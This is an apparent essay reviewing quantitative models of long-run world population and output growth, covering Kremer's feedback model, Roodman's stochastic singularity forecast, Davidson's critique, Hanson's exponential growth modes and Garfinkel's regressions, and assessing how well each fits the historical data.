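The economist Wim Naudé thinks the Industrial Revolution required at least six steps: a large population, knowledge, smaller families with better-educated children, good institutions, a culture of growth, and cheap energy. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Naudé (2026) borrowed a model that the astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised for the evolution of intelligent life. If an outcome requires k unlikely steps in sequence, the chance that all of them have happened by time t grows roughly as t^k. With six steps, doubling the time makes the outcome about 64 times as likely, so it tends to come late.

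The list is a fair summary of the literature, but the number six adds nothing to the explanation. Naudé took the first three steps from Galor's theory, in which they are parts of a single process, but Carter's formula treats each step as a separate chance event. When Naudé estimated k from existing figures for world output between AD 1 and 1700, he got 0.6. He then calculated what output would have been if k were 6, which lowers the figure for 1600 from $778 billion to $681 billion. This adjusts the data to fit the theory, so it provides no evidence for six steps.

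The exponent of 0.6 is not evidence for a single step either, because it depends on the formula's starting date. Naudé's regression uses AD 1. With a start at 10,000 BC, when farming began, the output figures for AD 1 and 1700 imply an exponent of about 8.

Naudé also dated the Industrial Revolution to about 1700, the point from which the yearly output figures best fit a power-law distribution. A single hyperbolic curve with a growth exponent β of about 0.6 would produce roughly the distribution he found, and Roodman's estimate of β is 0.55. Naudé's test therefore cannot show whether the Industrial Revolution was a separate event or a continuation of the earlier curve. Yakovenko's break near 1700 is better evidence of a separate event because it is based on a jump in the growth rate.

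### Which explanation is simpler

The main argument for a single process is that it explains a long stretch of history with few assumptions. Kremer wrote of his own model that it was "not clear why one would want to abandon it" when it agreed with the data over such a long period. He also objected to theories in which history consists of stagnation followed by a take-off, because they place the wheel, the plough, the compass and Euclid's geometry in a period of supposed stagnation and rarely predict when the take-off will come. Galor and Weil defend the search for one model because a theory that has to fit every period is easier to refute than one made for each.

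An explanation of the Industrial Revolution by coal or Protestantism covers only that event, and it would not have to change if growth in the previous ten thousand years had been quite different. Some of the historians' causes may also be products of a large population. Printing is profitable only where there are many readers, and big cities need a large countryside to feed them. Kuznets had argued that such cities make people more inventive. A defender of the loop can therefore accept much of the historians' evidence as a description of how the loop worked in practice.

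But the model that Kremer defended for its simplicity does not produce an industrial revolution. It has two parameters, a growth coefficient and a starting population, and income in it never rises. To get an industrial revolution, Kremer needed a population that adjusts slowly, Galor and Weil needed a threshold for schooling, and Jones needed a share for inventors that changes over time. Because that share can differ in each period, it can make up for almost any gap between the model and the population record. Simplicity is a reason to prefer one of two explanations when both fit the facts, but the simple model does not account for the Industrial Revolution.

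Kremer wrote that political and economic institutions remain critical for understanding shorter periods and differences between countries, because in those cases people's inventiveness varies a great deal compared with population. He argued that these differences average out over very long periods. The Industrial Revolution took a few generations and began in one country, so by his account population is a poor guide to it.

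### Why not China

China's size makes the point concrete. The table shows Kremer's regional figures, in millions.

| Year | Europe | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 58 | 115 | 86 |
| 1500 | 81 | 110 | 105 |
| 1700 | 120 | 160 | 165 |
| 1800 | 180 | 330 | 190 |

The United Kingdom had 8.4 million people in 1700, about a nineteenth of China's population. If people everywhere were equally inventive and each region had to rely on its own ideas, China should have industrialised first.

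Ideas spread, however, and Kremer's model works with any delay in their spread, so it doesn't predict which connected region will lead. The Industrial Revolution's start in Britain therefore doesn't contradict the loop, though it remains unexplained. The spread of ideas is also only part of the explanation, because British inventors developed the new textile machines and the steam engine as well as applying other people's ideas.

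Kremer also suggested that richer people are more inventive. If British incomes were twice as high as Chinese ones, each person's inventiveness would have to rise with more than the fourth power of income for Britain to produce as many ideas as China. But Kremer had shown that above the third power, adding people at a given level of technology reduces total invention. Income alone therefore cannot explain the British lead without undermining part of the argument that larger populations invent more. The explanation also needs some other difference between the countries, such as coal, institutions or culture.

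### Whether the loop sets the date

A natural compromise is that the loop explains roughly when industry arose and local causes explain where. Similarly, a dry summer explains why a forest burns in August, and a lightning strike explains which hillside burns first. But this works only if the loop narrows the date to a short period. If industry could have arisen at any time over a long period, local causes also explain when it did, just as lightning would explain the date of a fire in a forest that had been dry for years.

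The compromise holds up on a scale of millennia. With Kremer's coefficient and the English exponent on land, the five million people of 5000 BC would have taken about 50,000 years to double their technology, while the 610 million of 1700 would have taken about 400. An industrial revolution in 5000 BC was therefore extremely unlikely, whatever coal or customs a society had. The same reasoning makes one more likely in the Old World than in the Americas or Australia, which had few people and were cut off from everyone else's ideas.

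The feedback loop alone does not explain the timing of the Industrial Revolution, even to within a century. In the version of Kremer's model where population lags behind technology, income escapes Malthusian conditions at about four billion people if population can grow by at most 2% a year. The world reached that number in the mid-1970s, more than a century and a half too late for Britain. In 1800, when the world had 900 million people, population growth of less than 0.5% a year would have absorbed all the progress that the loop implies, and the United Kingdom's population had been growing by 0.7%. Whatever made British technology improve faster than the world's therefore explains when the escape happened in Britain, as well as why it happened there.

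Galor and Weil's model leads to a similar conclusion in a different way. At medium population sizes it has two stable states, one poor and without schooling, the other with schooling and rapid growth. The economy starts in the poor state and stays there until the population is so large that the poor state no longer exists. Galor and Weil note that a chance event, such as a burst of invention or education, could move the economy to the other state earlier, but they do not pursue this. If this happened in England, population determined when the jump became possible, and a local accident determined when and where it happened.

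Nobody has estimated the model's thresholds, so it is hard to say how long the jump might have been possible. Jones's figure of more than 300 years comes from changing only the rewards for inventors. Judging by Kremer's figures, the period could have been even longer. China had 105 million people in 1100, slightly more than Europe had in 1600, when English productivity began to grow. The cases are not equal, because Europeans in 1600 could draw on the ideas of a larger world population. But if a region of about 100 million people was large enough, Song China could have industrialised five centuries before Britain, and its population size does not explain why it did not.

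## 2020 to 2026: a model of world output with random shocks

The models described so far treat history as a smooth curve with errors scattered around it, but a plague or a lucky invention also changes what comes afterwards. David Roodman, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), built a model in which such shocks affect later growth. He circulated it in June 2020 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. It describes gross world product instead of population, because he considers output a better guide to a society's ability to innovate. Output growth has also slowed much less than population growth since the 1960s.

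### An economy that reinvests in everything

Roodman begins with a theory in which the world is a single factory. Its output Y depends on technology A, capital K, population P, human capital H (people's skills and education) and a fixed stock of natural resources R:

Y = A·K^0.3·P^0.3·H^0.3·R^0.1.

People consume part of the output and invest the rest in the inputs, which also wear out, die or fall out of use. The table gives the values he chose for illustration, mostly from modern data.

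| Input | Share of output invested in it | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Capital | 25% | 3% |
| Population | 20% | 2% |
| Human capital | 4% | 2% |

Investment in population means the food and care that keep people alive. As technology improves, families in the model gradually have fewer children and educate them more. For technology, the equation is

dA/dt = 0.025·A^θ·Y − 0.001·A,

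where θ measures how existing technology affects the results of research spending. If θ is zero, the same spending always adds the same amount to technology. If θ is negative, ideas get harder to find. Because Y already contains A, θ is equal to Kremer's φ minus one.

A simplified example shows why growth accelerates. It starts with one unit of each input, leaves out losses and resources, and sets θ to zero. Each generation then adds an amount equal to its output to every input.

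| Generation | Each input | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

If technology is fixed, output doubles every generation, so growth is exponential. If technology improves, output multiplies by 4, then by 9, then by 49. In continuous time, the growth exponent β in this second case is exactly 0.5, because technology and the bundle of other inputs both have size z. Output is therefore z², and its growth rate is proportional to z, the square root of output.

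Harder discovery weakens the acceleration but need not end it. Let c be the sum of the exponents on the inputs, other than technology, that respond to output. Growth accelerates, provided the economy is growing at all, if

c > −θ/(1−θ).

In the illustration c is 0.9, so θ can fall almost to −9. Roodman estimated θ at about −3 from US research spending between 1930 and 2015. At that value, each time technology doubles, the same spending adds only one eighth as much to it. Growth would still accelerate, but β would be only about 0.15 if c were 1.

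Most growth theory predicts steady growth because it assumes steady growth in some of the inputs. In Robert Solow's 1950s model, the standard starting point, technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates set outside the model. When Roodman made every input depend on output, constant growth became practically impossible, and an economy either shrank towards nothing or exploded. Two of his simulations began with a population of 1. Technology, capital and human capital each started at 0.03117 in the first and 0.03107 in the second. The first economy stagnated for thousands of years and then exploded around 1800, while the second decayed. Roodman chose the first starting value to produce that date, so the simulation does not predict when growth takes off, but it does show that one set of equations can produce both long stagnation and sudden growth.

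### History as one random path

These equations have no general solution, so Roodman replaced them with a single equation for output. He justified this by showing that when one input in such an economy approaches infinity, all the others explode or collapse at the same moment. Each exploding input also comes to follow the general growth law. The single equation cannot represent the Malthusian regime, which needs at least two variables, population and income.

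He objects to how earlier statistical work treated errors. Kremer's regression gave the growth rate in each period its own independent error. If this is right for five-year periods, a lucky first five years leaves a larger economy, which then grows faster in the next five. Over ten years the errors therefore compound and become lopsided, with a long tail of very fast growth. Kremer's method nevertheless uses the same kind of error for periods of every length.

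To make the errors consistent, Roodman used stochastic calculus, the mathematics of quantities that receive a random push at every instant. His equation is

dY = (s·Y^(1+β) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+β))·dW.

- s measures how strongly reinvested output raises output, and corresponds to the constant a in the general growth law.
- β is the growth exponent.
- δ is a constant rate of growth or loss that does not depend on the size of the economy.
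- σ sets the size of the shocks.
- dW is the random push, which averages zero and is independent of all earlier pushes.

Without δ and σ, this is the general growth law. If s is zero, the economy grows or shrinks at a constant average rate, with shocks.

A shock affects everything after it because growth depends on the current level of output. If β is 0.55, a disaster that halves output cuts the later growth rate by about a third. Roodman plotted 20 simulated histories from the same start in 10,000 BC. One exploded by 3000 BC, and others had not exploded by AD 5000.

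Roodman estimated the four parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that made the whole recorded series most probable. Given output at one date, his equation assigns a probability to every possible level at the next, however far apart the dates are. These probabilities can be calculated because the substitution X = Y^(−β), which generalises the 1/N in the straight-line test, turns the equation into one common in finance whose solution was already known.

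Roodman's method recovered β more precisely than Kremer's when he applied both to simulated histories with a known β of 0.552. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 with his method and 0.136 with Kremer's. But the simulated histories came from his own equation, so the comparison does not show which method works better on real history.

### The data and the estimates

Roodman calculated output by multiplying estimates of population and income per person. His estimate for 10,000 BC is $1.6 billion, from 4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year. His estimate for 2019 is $73.6 trillion (both in 1990 dollars). The population figures before 1500 come from McEvedy and Jones, so the output estimates before then also rely on their guesswork.

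The incomes are even less certain. Where Maddison gave no figure, Roodman assumed that income moved with population. As a result, income in his data falls from $551 to $541 in the century of the Black Death, although he acknowledges that European incomes probably rose then. He gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones.

| Data | β | Standard error | Median year of infinite output or population |
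|---|---|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BC, once a decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2047 |
| Output from 10,000 BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 2073 |
| Output from one million BC, once a decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 2041 |
| Output from one million BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 2060 |
| Population from 10,000 BC, once a decade after 1950 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 2175 |

Roodman mildly prefers the estimates in the first row because yearly figures include booms and slumps that soon reverse, which biases β downwards, and because the older data reach back before language. A β of 0.55 means that each doubling of output raises its growth rate by about 47%. When he scaled the early output figures up or down by as much as their estimated uncertainty, β stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050.

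The paper describes an explosion as "all but inevitable", although he had hoped that random shocks would make the singularity merely possible. Starting from output in 2019, the chance that it never happens is about 1 in 10^69. Like von Foerster's error bound, this figure assumes that the equation is right and will stay right. Shocks in the model can delay growth along the path but cannot change the equation.

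The median date has also moved. The same method put the explosion in 2031 when it used data up to 2000, and in 2047 when it used data up to 2019. The predicted date moved back 16 years with 19 more years of data, which is poor performance for a forecast.

By contrast, the estimates from the million-year series with yearly modern data imply a 98% chance that an economy starting from the output of one million BC never takes off. Roodman suggests that either humanity was extremely lucky or the model is substantially incomplete, and he thinks it surely is incomplete.

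### How well the equation fits

Most of the recorded output levels lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC. Roodman called his model the best statistical representation of world economic history he had seen. The percentile comparison is a lenient test, because he estimated the model's parameters from the same record. The simulated histories also take off at dates thousands of years apart, so a path can stay near the middle even if it grows for centuries much faster or slower than the model predicts.

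A stricter test compares each observation with the distribution the equation predicts from the previous one. If the equation is right, the observations should be spread evenly across the percentiles of their predicted distributions, and the percentiles of successive observations should be unrelated. In the preferred estimate, the spread is acceptable, though 35 observations are too few for a demanding test. Successive percentiles, however, are clearly related (p = 0.007). With yearly modern data, the equation fails both tests.

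Roodman then estimated the model repeatedly, each time using only the data before a given date, and simulated what came next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though by then the estimates included the earlier industrial growth. If the shocks were independent, the chance that three given successive observations would all be above the 90th percentile would be about one in a thousand. The four observations from 1990 onwards were all at low percentiles.

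These runs are evidence against shocks that are independent over time. Growth rose in the nineteenth century and stayed high for generations, and more recently something has held it down for decades. The Industrial Revolution therefore looks like a change in the growth process, and Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth had broken with the past.

The shocks are also too large for modern times. At the 2019 level of output, the estimated σ implies that growth in a typical year differs from its expected rate by about ten percentage points, but in Roodman's data yearly growth stayed between −1% and 7.3% from 1950 to 2019. He had warned that this might happen, because he chose the form of the shock term to keep the equation solvable, and that form ties the size of the shocks to β. Shocks this large make recent growth look less unusual than it is.

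### What Roodman makes of the infinity

Roodman wanted an "outside view", a forecast based on how often similar things have happened before, to compare with the usual "inside view" that population will level off and growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. He does not forecast infinite output, but he thinks the inside view underestimates how unstable the world economy is.

Like Johansen and Sornette, he treats the singularity as a sign that the model leaves out something that must eventually matter. For example, inventions take time to spread, and people change how much they invest when circumstances change, but neither fact rules out enormous growth. The limits of nature might rule it out, so he reran the multi-input simulation with resources that renew slowly and that production uses up. The explosion came about a thousand years earlier, because resources had been growing too. Growth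 then exhausted the resources, and output fell to zero.

The simulation assumes that people keep investing in the same way as resources disappear, and Roodman hopes it is unrealistic. But it shows that a model can produce accelerating growth for millennia without output ever becoming infinite. He therefore interprets his result as a tendency to diverge, which could lead to another great acceleration, most plausibly through artificial intelligence, or to a collapse.

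This claim is more modest and better supported than the date of 2047, but it is hard to test, because some version of an unstable system would be compatible with growth speeding up, staying steady for a century or collapsing. The instability comes largely from the assumption that every input responds to output. If population does not, the argument is considerably weaker.

### Davidson's objections to the forecast

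Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argued that the assumption has failed. In rich countries since about 1880, extra output has made people richer and better educated but has not increased their number.

If θ is −3, growth accelerates only when c is above 0.75. In Roodman's illustration, c is 0.9 if population responds to output and 0.6 if it does not, so growth stops accelerating once population stops responding. Davidson sees the slow growth since 1960 as confirmation that such models are reliable only while population responds to output. That is a sensible reading, but it also means that the best data can no longer be used to test the theory. Any test must rely on the pre-modern data, which he considers very uncertain.

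Davidson's other main objection is to the correlated errors. He points out that the equation treats slow recent growth as bad luck that will not continue, so it predicts that growth will return at once to the long-run path. For 2019 it predicts about 7% a year, when actual growth was about 3%. Under the singularity formula from the first section, with β at 0.55, output becomes infinite in 26 years if growth starts at 7.1% a year, but in 51 years, around 2070, if it starts at the 3.6% that the world averaged between 2010 and 2019.

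To see how much this matters, Davidson built a simpler model. It divides history into periods in which output grew by a factor of 1.6 and records the factor by which the growth rate changed from each period to the next. To simulate the future, it starts with the current growth rate and multiplies it each period by a change drawn at random from this record, with recent changes more likely to be drawn. A slow decade therefore lowers growth in all later decades.

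| First year of growth above 30% | Roodman's model | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2034 | 2036 |
| 50% chance by | 2043 | 2093 |
| Chance that it never happens | practically none | 15% |

Persistent slow growth accounts for most of the delay, 30 to 50 years on its own. Davidson thinks Roodman's model returns to the long-run trend too fast, and that his own overcorrects by allowing no return at all. His model also loses the link to economic theory, because it draws its changes in growth from past ones. Neither model allows for the break between output and population, so even the 2093 date comes from continuing a historical pattern whose main cause, in Davidson's view, has stopped operating.

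### One equation, but not one mechanism

The fit supports a single equation as a rough description of world output since 10,000 BC. It is very weak evidence that a single mechanism produced that output, because several mechanisms lead to the same equation, as with the population curves. Roodman shows in his derivation that a family of economies with different inputs and parameters comes to follow approximately this equation as growth explodes.

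The estimate of β could still help to choose between mechanisms if it implied believable values for their parameters. Assuming that every input responds to output and that c is 1, Roodman converts a β of 0.55 into a θ of about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18. So over the long run, research spending was about as productive at high levels of technology as at low ones. But the American data give a θ of −3, and Kremer had argued that φ is at most 1, which means that θ is at most zero. Roodman answers that ideas may have become harder to find recently without any such trend over the longer run of history. In that case, the mechanism's parameters changed, so a single law with fixed constants did not hold throughout.

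Income per person is harder to model. When Roodman fitted the same equation to it, β was 1.7, and the typical simulated history became infinite before 6600 BC. The equation works for total output because it does not distinguish growth in population from growth in income per person. A curve can therefore fit total output without explaining why income per person began to rise after 1800, but a single mechanism has to explain that change.

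The statistical comparison is also narrow. Roodman's test firmly rejects a constant average growth rate over the whole 12,000 years, but few people defend that view. He did not run the same test against the kind of alternative Garfinkel has pressed, in which there were a few long periods of steady growth, each faster than the last.

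## 2000 to 2026: one accelerating curve or a series of steady stages

History books usually divide the economic past into long eras separated by revolutions. In this account, growth was slow and steady while people foraged, faster but still steady once they farmed, and faster again after industry arrived. An accelerating curve can describe the same totals, but it implies that growth also sped up between the revolutions. If it did, a single feedback mechanism is easier to defend.

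### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson modelled world output as a combination of exponential growth modes, long periods in which output grows by a roughly constant percentage a year. Output from a faster mode starts far below that of a slower one, eventually overtakes it, and then sets the growth rate of the whole economy.

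To join two modes with outputs x and y, Hanson used a formula that economists apply to inputs that can partly replace each other:

Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

If a is 1, the two outputs add up. If a is very large, Y equals the larger of the two, so the growth rate jumps when one overtakes the other. If a is close to zero, the change is very gradual. The overall growth rate is always a weighted average of the two modes' rates, with weight y^a/(x^a + y^a) on the faster mode.

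Hanson's preferred version has three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the largest | Doublings of output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | 144 times |

The estimate of a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which implies a fairly abrupt change. Hanson attributes this to hunting and farming competing for the same land and labour. For the change from farming to industry, a is only 0.094. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farms, so the two grew together for a long time.

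Hanson also tried a plain sum of exponentials. It needed four modes, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and he found the 58-year mode hard to interpret. That mode seems to serve only to slow the transition to industry.

### How well the modes fit

Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. He gave the average error as 1.7% for the three joined modes, 1.8% for the sum of four and 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. He measured output as the number of people it could support at subsistence, and the errors are probably percentages of the logarithm of that number. They cannot be percentages of output itself, because the output series falls by 10% between 1250 and 1300 and then rises by 26% by 1340, and no smooth curve comes within 2% of figures like that. For the output of AD 1, an error of 1.8% in the logarithm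 means an error of about 40% in output, and 10% means an error of about sevenfold.

The modes still fit much better than the hyperbola, but each version has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three at most. A fairer test is to forecast data not used to fit the model. Fitted only to figures up to 1900, the sum of four modes predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in the data. The three joined modes, which Hanson preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth.

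The foraging mode has very little support. Hanson replaced the older population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC with two newer ones, 10,000 people in 2,000,000 BC and half a million in about 750,000 BC. The two million years of steady growth are inferred from these two estimates and a third, four million people in 10,000 BC. Roodman found that the middle estimate appears to contain an arithmetic error, because the area and population density behind it imply 9.65 million people. With that figure, the population would have shrunk by more than half before farming began. The earliest estimate comes from genetic data and measures the effective population, not the number of people alive.

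There is plenty of data on the industrial mode, but in the preferred version its growth rate keeps rising instead of holding steady. The formula gives growth of about 0.25% a year in 1620, 0.6% in 1720, 1.3% in 1820, 3% in 1920 and 5.5% in 2020, on the way to a final rate of about 11%. Hanson's curve therefore accelerates almost as smoothly as a hyperbola for four centuries. Its rate for 2020 is also too high, since world output grew by 3.6% a year in the 2010s, or a little over 4% with the allowance for new kinds of goods in the series Hanson used.

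### Why two transitions are too few

The economy grew 246 times faster under farming than under hunting, and 144 times faster under industry than under farming. Hanson took these similar speed-ups as a guide to the next transition. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, with a doubling time of 34 million years, and growth under hunting was again about 150 times faster than that. If another mode arrived with a similar speed-up, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. In a later abstract, Hanson put the doubling time in days and called the evidence weak.

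Two speed-ups are very little evidence for a rule. If each were drawn at random from between tenfold and a thousandfold, uniformly on a logarithmic scale, they would be at least as close in ratio as 246 and 144 about one time in five. The brain data add a third value, but Hanson conceded that brain size is not obviously comparable with economic output.

The timing is even less regular. If the industrial era had lasted for as many doublings as the hunting or farming era, the next transition would have come in 1976 or 1996. Hanson counted the doublings differently and got dates between 2067 and 2120.

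Taken literally, the equation also requires every growth mode to exist from the beginning. In the sum of four exponentials, industry doubles every 15 years and overtakes the rest in 1903. Extending that curve back to AD 1 gives industrial output far below a trillionth of a trillionth of a dollar a year. Hanson suggested, more sensibly, that a new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. He also suggested that the number of chances to discover one might rise with the size of the economy. In both cases, size still determines when growth speeds up, so steady stages are compatible with a feedback from size to growth, though not with one that works continuously.

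Hanson later proposed an archaeological test of his model in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*. He predicted that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was well established 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. He saw support in signs that complex tools and settled life had older roots than archaeologists once thought. But in his fitted equation, where a is 2.4, the growth rate stays within a factor of two of the foraging rate until about 8000 BC and then changes over a few thousand years. Evidence for a slow start to farming therefore counts against the fitted curve.

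### Three steady stages on one hyperbola

With few observations, steady stages of growth can be indistinguishable from a hyperbola. Suppose a population of one million grows by 0.01% a year until it reaches ten million, then by 0.1% a year until it reaches 100 million, and then by 1% a year until it reaches a billion. The growth rate is constant within each stage, and the stages last about 23,026, 2,303 and 230 years.

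A simple hyperbola, N = 25,584/(25,584 − t), with N in millions and t in years from the start, passes through the beginning and end of every stage.

| Years from the start | Stages (millions) | Hyperbola (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11,513 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 23,026 | 10 | 10 |
| 24,177 | 32 | 18 |
| 25,328 | 100 | 100 |
| 25,444 | 316 | 182 |
| 25,559 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

It would be impossible to tell the curves apart from estimates at only the four dates where they meet, and Kremer's regression on those estimates would give a perfect straight line through the origin. Within each stage, the curves differ by a factor of at most 1.9, and estimates of ancient populations can easily be wrong by that much.

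Adding observations helps less than one might expect. With three estimates per stage, evenly spaced in time, a regression of the logarithm of the growth rate on the logarithm of population gives a growth exponent β of 0.9 and an R² of 0.90. Anyone who looked only at these two numbers would conclude that growth had accelerated throughout and miss that the growth rate was flat within each stage.

The match works because each stage is ten times as fast as the last and begins with ten times as many people. In general, stages lie along a curve whose β is the number of doublings in the growth rate divided by the number of doublings in size. Hanson's modes come close to the simple hyperbola. Output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting stage, and the growth rate doubled 7.9 times in the step to farming, which gives a β of 0.89. The step from farming to industry gives 0.95. Roodman pointed out that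 if such stages continued indefinitely, each much shorter than the last, output would reach infinity at a finite date.

### How economists estimate past output

Hanson and most later writers on output rely on two sets of figures, one by Bradford De Long and one by Angus Maddison. De Long and Maddison each multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person, and the income estimates for years before 1500 are mostly assumptions.

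According to De Long, Maddison assumed that between 1500 and 1820 income stayed constant in Asia and Africa, and rose by 0.1% a year in Latin America and eastern Europe and 0.2% in western Europe. One can extend the series to before 1500 by assuming constant income near subsistence. Almost all the growth in income therefore falls in recent centuries. According to Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001), population rose 22-fold and income per person 13-fold over the last millennium, so output rose nearly 300-fold.

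In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (1998), De Long preferred to derive early incomes from population growth, reasoning that people in a Malthusian world multiply faster when they are better off. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each additional percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and he used this relationship to infer earlier incomes. His figures imply an income of roughly $340 per person when population is not growing, and $404 in AD 1, when it was growing by about 0.055% a year.

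He then allowed for new kinds of goods. About three quarters of modern spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied income growth since 1800 by a further factor of four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. The table shows how many times larger population and output became in each period, depending on these choices.

| Period | Population | Output, constant income before 1500 | Output, De Long's preferred series | Preferred series without the allowance |
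|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 43 | 43 | 50 | 50 |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1800 to 2000 | 7 | 217 | 234 | 59 |

If income per person is constant at $115 a year, output is Y = 115·N and grows at the same rate as population. If the growth rate of population is a·N^β, the growth rate of output is a·(Y/115)^β, which has the same exponent. Fitting a curve to output before 1500 then only repeats the population fit in different units. De Long's preferred method lets income vary somewhat, but he computed that variation from population growth, so it adds no new evidence either.

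The allowance for new goods matters more for the choice between a curve and stages, because it quadruples growth after 1800 and leaves earlier growth unchanged. Hanson used the series that includes it, and AI Impacts used the one that does not. Roodman rejected it, arguing that the variety and quality of goods also improved between 800 and 1800 by an unknown amount. He also checked De Long's backward projection against Maddison's later estimates. Maddison had income falling from $467 to $453 between AD 1 and 1000, then rising to $566 by 1500. De Long's method has it rising from $404 to $494 and then only to $512, so it put most of the rise before 1000, while Maddison's estimates put all of it after.

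Skeletons offer some independent support for nearly constant income. In Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of his paper, De Long added that adult men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 inches both today and before farming, and that heights showed no consistent trend during the farming era. This suggests that farmers stayed poor for thousands of years, but heights cannot show whether their income rose by a tenth or a third, a difference that matters when estimating an exponent. De Long acknowledged that data were lacking.

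### Garfinkel's regressions

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, asked whether the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming to the twentieth century. Using population as a stand-in for output before industrialization, he ran regressions on the McEvedy and Jones figures that Kremer had used. He also compared those figures with genetic studies and with archaeologists' regional series based on radiocarbon-dated remains. Garfinkel concluded that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC trace back to a single speculative paragraph.

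He fitted the general growth law to the growth rates, starting in 10,000 BC and adding one observation at a time.

| Data | Estimated exponent |
|---|---|
| Up to 1700 | between about −0.2 and 0.5 |
| Extending the end date step by step | not clearly above 0 until about 1750 |
| Giving longer periods more weight | above 0 but below 1 for most end dates |
| The same, without 10,000 to 5000 BC | not clearly above 0 until roughly the Industrial Revolution |

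Without the industrial era, the data are consistent with constant growth but not with a simple hyperbola. The one observation that favours acceleration covers the arrival of farming, when the stage model also has the growth rate change. Garfinkel fitted curves directly to population from 5000 BC until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution, and an exponential fitted better than a simple hyperbola. Birchenall had reached a similar result by a different method.

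However, the range of −0.2 to 0.5 is too wide to establish steady growth. In Kremer's series, population rose about 120-fold between 5000 BC and 1700. An exponent of 0.25, halfway between zero and the top of the range, would mean that the growth rate slightly more than tripled over those 6,700 years, and the estimates are too rough to confirm or rule that out.

Garfinkel's objection to the full-sample result applies whatever the quality of the early figures. If population had not grown before 1700 and had then grown by a steady 2% a year, a regression on the whole period would still give an exponent above zero. Kremer's finding that β is about 1 for the full series therefore shows that growth rose, which every theory accepts, but gives little evidence of when.

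The radiocarbon series mostly show large bursts of growth lasting a few thousand years or less, which archaeologists often linked to the start of intensive farming in a region. In many regions the population then stayed flat or fell. This looks more like stages than a smooth curve. But remains do not track population consistently, and Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that these data carry almost no information about the question.

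### Why Garfinkel leans towards distinct transitions

Because the population figures are so inconclusive, Garfinkel relied on other evidence. He noted that economic historians mostly describe the Industrial Revolution as a change in how growth worked. He also argued that growth came from different sources before and after it. In his account, China's growth between 200 and 1800 came largely from new crops, drained marshes, terraced hills and better markets, and only a little from machines. Dependence on plants for energy also limited output before coal.

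He also pointed to differences between modern countries. South Korea's output has at times grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's, although the two began with much in common. Bad institutions can evidently slow growth for decades, and growth can surge when they change. If something similar held back every country before 1800, removing it would produce a new stage of growth without any change in population.

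The Korean case shows that barriers can matter a great deal within a country, but not that one barrier held back the whole world for thousands of years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that a long list of differences between farming and industrial economies makes a sudden change less likely, since many independent changes at different times would add up to a gradual one. Garfinkel replied that historians believe many of these changes did happen within the same few centuries and that some caused others, as in Robert Allen's account of British wages and coal. Garfinkel did not hold the view strongly, and thought that, without good data, a noisy hyperbola and a change of stage were at least comparably plausible.

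### Roodman's reply

Roodman, whose model of world output allows random shocks, objected in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel was mainly testing whether the exponent equals 1, when the important question is whether it exceeds 0. Roodman's own estimate for output, 0.55, is well below 1 but still leads to a singularity. Garfinkel accepted this and explained that he had begun with an exponent of 1 and only partly revised the study, because the radiocarbon graphs are too crude to distinguish 0 from any value much smaller than 1.

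Roodman also objected that neither Garfinkel nor Hanson had specified how the errors behave. Any curve fits any data if the errors can be anything, and Roodman's example was the Manhattan skyline. Errors that follow a pattern reveal a wrong curve. In the worked example, the hyperbola lies below the true population throughout every stage, so its errors would keep the same sign for thousands of years. Kremer had tested his errors for this kind of pattern. Garfinkel ignored the errors in the example of growth jumping in 1700, so Roodman thought the attack on Kremer's regressions went too far.

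Roodman was right about the method, but the errors of his own model also come in runs, as they would if a new stage had begun around 1800. He acknowledged that growth may be better described as episodic. He had chosen the simpler curve partly because shocks are easier to treat properly with it.

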